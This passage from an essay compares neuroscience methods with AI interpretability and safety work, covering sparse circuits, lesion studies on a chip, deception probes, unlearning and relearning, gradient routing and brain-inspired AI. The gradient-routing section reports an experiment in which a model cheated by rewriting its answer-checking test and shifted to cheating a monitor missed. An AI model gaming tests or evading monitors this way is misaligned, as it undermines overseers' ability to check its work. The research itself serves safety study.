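One objection to both arguments is that brains have to save energy and wiring, and ordinary networks don't. Pope agrees that these constraints may make brains easier to interpret, but he sees this as a reason for optimism because engineers could impose similar constraints on networks.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely impaired the model's performance on the task, so the rest of the network couldn't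 easily replace it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that people can interpret many of the nonzero weights individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

This supports Pope's claim that limits on wiring make a network easier to understand. It also weakens any inference from brains to ordinary networks, which have no such limits. The experiments don't fully support his conclusion, which concerns systems that are both interpretable and highly capable, because the sparse models retain only some of an ordinary model's ability with language. The 2025 researchers also trained sparse models together with translations into the activity of an existing ordinary model. If that works well, people might use an interpretable model to study a more capable one.

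### What makes networks easier to study

Chris Olah, who studies the insides of artificial networks, lists differences that favour his field in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021).

| | Brain | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A small sample of cells, with noise | Every unit, for any number of inputs |
| Connections | Wiring diagrams lack strengths | Every weight is available |
| Early vision | About 150 million neurons in human V1 | About 1,000 distinct units in InceptionV1 |
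| Finding what excites a cell | Mostly by choosing stimuli, or with a network as a stand-in | Adjust an image until the unit responds strongly |
| Intervening | Light can silence or activate some cells | Anyone can change any unit or weight |
| Repeating a study | Every brain is different and keeps changing | Everyone can study the same file |

The third row depends on convolutional networks reusing the same weights across an image. Olah also avoids having to decide whether an experiment justifies an animal's suffering, though he thinks people should ask when networks might deserve moral consideration too.

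The differences Olah describes support an inference, unlike most differences between the source and target of an analogy. If neuroscientists discovered something despite these obstacles, people who study networks should be able to discover something comparable. This holds only if networks aren't inherently much harder to understand than brains. Superposition might make them much harder, and a language model with over 100,000 units is harder to work through than the early layers of InceptionV1.

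Olah also uses a different analogy in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, comparing a network's weights to a compiled computer program, the file of machine instructions produced from a programmer's readable code. Interpretability is then like reverse engineering, which recovers the program's logic from that file. If the comparison holds, people should expect to find an algorithm, but not necessarily a separate part for each ability.

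### A chip as a laboratory animal

Complete access to a system doesn't guarantee that the usual methods will explain it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience's methods to the processor used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console, a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation that recorded the state of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, which are tiny switches. They treated the start-up of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

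They first removed each transistor in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 included some that only one game needed. If only *Donkey Kong* needs one transistor and only *Space Invaders* needs another, the chip shows a double dissociation, but neither transistor is specialised for a game. Each does a simple job, such as helping to add two numbers, that only one game happens to need while starting up.

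Other methods also produced results that looked informative. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none of those shown had a direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions had rhythms much like a brain's, but these were only by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers (both are small stores for numbers) during *Pitfall*. Reducing all the activity to six patterns revealed the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory, but not how the chip processes information.

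A chip is an imperfect comparison for a network. Engineers reuse the same simple circuits throughout a chip, and one broken transistor can stop it from working, whereas a network usually survives the loss of one unit. Jonas and Kording also say that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they had isolated a single operation instead of using a whole game. The experiments that gave language models pairs of nearly identical sums come closer to isolating a single operation.

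In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes testing neuroscience methods on trained networks, because they are more like brains than a chip is. She sees an advantage in not knowing how the networks work, since researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it. She grades a method lowest if it gives no interpretable result, higher if it offers some intuition, higher still if it suggests a specific new experiment, and highest if that experiment confirms the idea.

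Suppose a network identifies handwritten digits in noisy images, and a method is meant to separate the activity that represents the digit from the activity that represents the noise. If the method works, removing the "noise" activity should improve the network's accuracy. If accuracy doesn't improve, the method's explanation is plausible but unsupported. Lindsay's paper proposes such tests and reports no new results, but it cites earlier experiments in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. Networks with more selective units sometimes performed worse.

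These results suggest that safety researchers should call a set of units a deception part only if removing it prevents deception in situations that played no role in finding it and leaves honest conversation about other people's beliefs intact. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect something such as deception from a network's activity. A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies deception, as with the transistors that seemed to track brightness. Removing units may also stop a model from lying in one test only because that test depends on an operation those units perform.

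### Removed abilities that come back

Ngo's last step is now the best-tested part of his argument. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports an early test on small language models that identified names of people and places. The researchers deleted the units most important for this task, and performance collapsed. After two more passes through the training data, one model's average score was within 0.022 of its score before the deletion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The concepts had moved to other units in earlier layers.

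That retraining used the same task the researchers had damaged. Ngo hoped that training on other material would leave the trait out, and studies of "unlearning", in which developers train a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject such as dangerous biology, come closer to testing this. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), nearly all of the biology score returned after 200 steps of further training. For older methods, training on ordinary encyclopaedia text was enough. The paper's own method resisted that text better, but not related scientific papers. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. It also cites a study which concluded that existing methods mainly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

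Some newer methods make removed material harder to relearn. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents a method that reduced how much a model relearned without lowering its score on a general-knowledge test. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), material removed by a new method returned far less than material removed by two older ones. But the model treated with the new method scored 0.405 for general usefulness, compared with 0.593 for a model that had never seen the material. In the same study, no removed material returned for any method when one common training algorithm was used, so that test couldn't distinguish thorough from superficial removal.

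### Choosing the location in advance

Developers can also choose where a network will store an ability before the network learns it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method in which some training examples change only chosen units. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers directed what it learned from 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers, then removed those units. Even after they retrained the model on virology, its error had risen by 0.182 on texts about dangerous biology, compared with 0.032 on ordinary web pages.

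Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model on Wikipedia and reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each block for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parts. The researchers switched those parts off for some other articles, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The model then needed 350 steps of training on text that was half biology to match the error of a model that had learned biology normally. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 50. A model trained without any articles on biology or related subjects also needed 350, which suggests that the knowledge was mostly absent from the edited model and not just hidden.

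The method tolerates labelling mistakes better than leaving out data does. In a smaller model that learned English and Spanish, the researchers left 144 million pieces of Spanish text unlabelled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as a normal model would learn from 965,000 pieces, or 0.7 per cent as many. Once the reserved units start to specialise, unlabelled Spanish text changes them more than it changes the others. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability. The models were small, with at most 254 million weights. Removing knowledge also doesn't stop someone from supplying it in the prompt.

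Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave one model separate removable parts for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch on the virology part for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. With a part removed, the model was about as hard to retrain on that topic as one that had never seen the data, at least with the roughly half a million pieces of text they used. This worked in models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. Removing a part doesn't reduce performance on its topic to zero. In an experiment with children's stories, the model without its part for one topic predicted stories on that topic as well as a normal model does after 61 per cent of its training, presumably because all children's stories have much in common. The figure was similar, 65 per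 cent, for a model trained without those stories.

Ngo also suggested letting a network misbehave in limited ways during training, so that it would develop a part for misbehaviour that people could remove. Ward, Hu and colleagues came close to testing this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026). They rewarded a model with 8 billion weights for solving arithmetic puzzles in code. The model also returned the test that checked its answer, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. A monitor caught only the crudest form of cheating.

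When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to a kind the monitor missed and used it in about 26 per cent of attempts. In their own method, cheating earned its usual reward, but flagged attempts could change only a set of added units that would later be removed. The model cheated in up to 38 per cent of attempts before the researchers removed those units and almost never afterwards. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training, in a version where cheating was impossible. When they trained the same added units without directing the learning to particular units, the model still cheated in about 22 per cent of attempts after the removal. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its later cheating but didn't eliminate it, although this approach worked as well as the new method when only half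 of the puzzles allowed cheating.

This is encouraging for removing a trait that a monitor can at least partly detect, but the program would have nothing to direct if no monitor ever caught the deception. The method also needed a second set of tasks that didn't allow cheating, to train the model without its sacrificial units. None of these methods supports Ngo's inference from brains, because the engineers chose the location instead of finding a part that had formed by itself. This is more like genes fixing the position of reward cells than like searching for a language area after a stroke.

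### Building in what makes people safe

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues argue that engineers should make AI more like the brain instead of waiting for similarities to appear. People cope well with unfamiliar situations and often cooperate, which the researchers attribute to the brain's architecture and learning rules. They evaluate eight proposals for using neuroscience to make AI safer and describe many as embryonic.

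The proposal researchers have tried most is to study networks with neuroscience's methods. They have applied localisers, lesions and tests of conscious access to language models, with mixed results. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, point out that this work doesn't require the network to resemble a brain. A neuroscientist wants to match a network's components to brain areas, while an AI researcher wants to know how those components produce the output.

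Another proposal is to build digital twins of sensory systems, work out what makes them robust, and build the same features into AI. Twins of mouse visual cortex already predict the responses of living neurons well enough to find stimuli that excite them. It is less clear whether copying sensory areas would give AI human robustness, because single neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex are also fairly easy to disrupt. A third proposal is to train AI on brain data. Merlin and Toneva trained language models this way, but only to make them less brain-like, and they didn't test safety.

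The other proposals are further from being tested. One would infer the reward signals that shape human behaviour, which is close to Byrnes's project and depends on the same untested ideas about how drives become values. Others would scale up probabilistic models of human reasoning or train AI through stages modelled on evolution. The remaining two would simulate brains, one from recordings of activity and behaviour and the other in biophysical detail. Mineault and colleagues expect a complete solution based on detailed simulation to be many years away and to use computation very inefficiently.

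The case for copying brains also has to meet Hesse's causal condition. People may cooperate partly because of how their brains work, but also because of upbringing, laws and the fact that no individual can overpower everyone else. An AI system that had a human-like brain and could make thousands of copies of itself would lack that last restraint, which looks like an essential difference. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war and favour their own groups, so they recommend copying only selected features. One of their examples is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, which people use to lie as well as to help one another.
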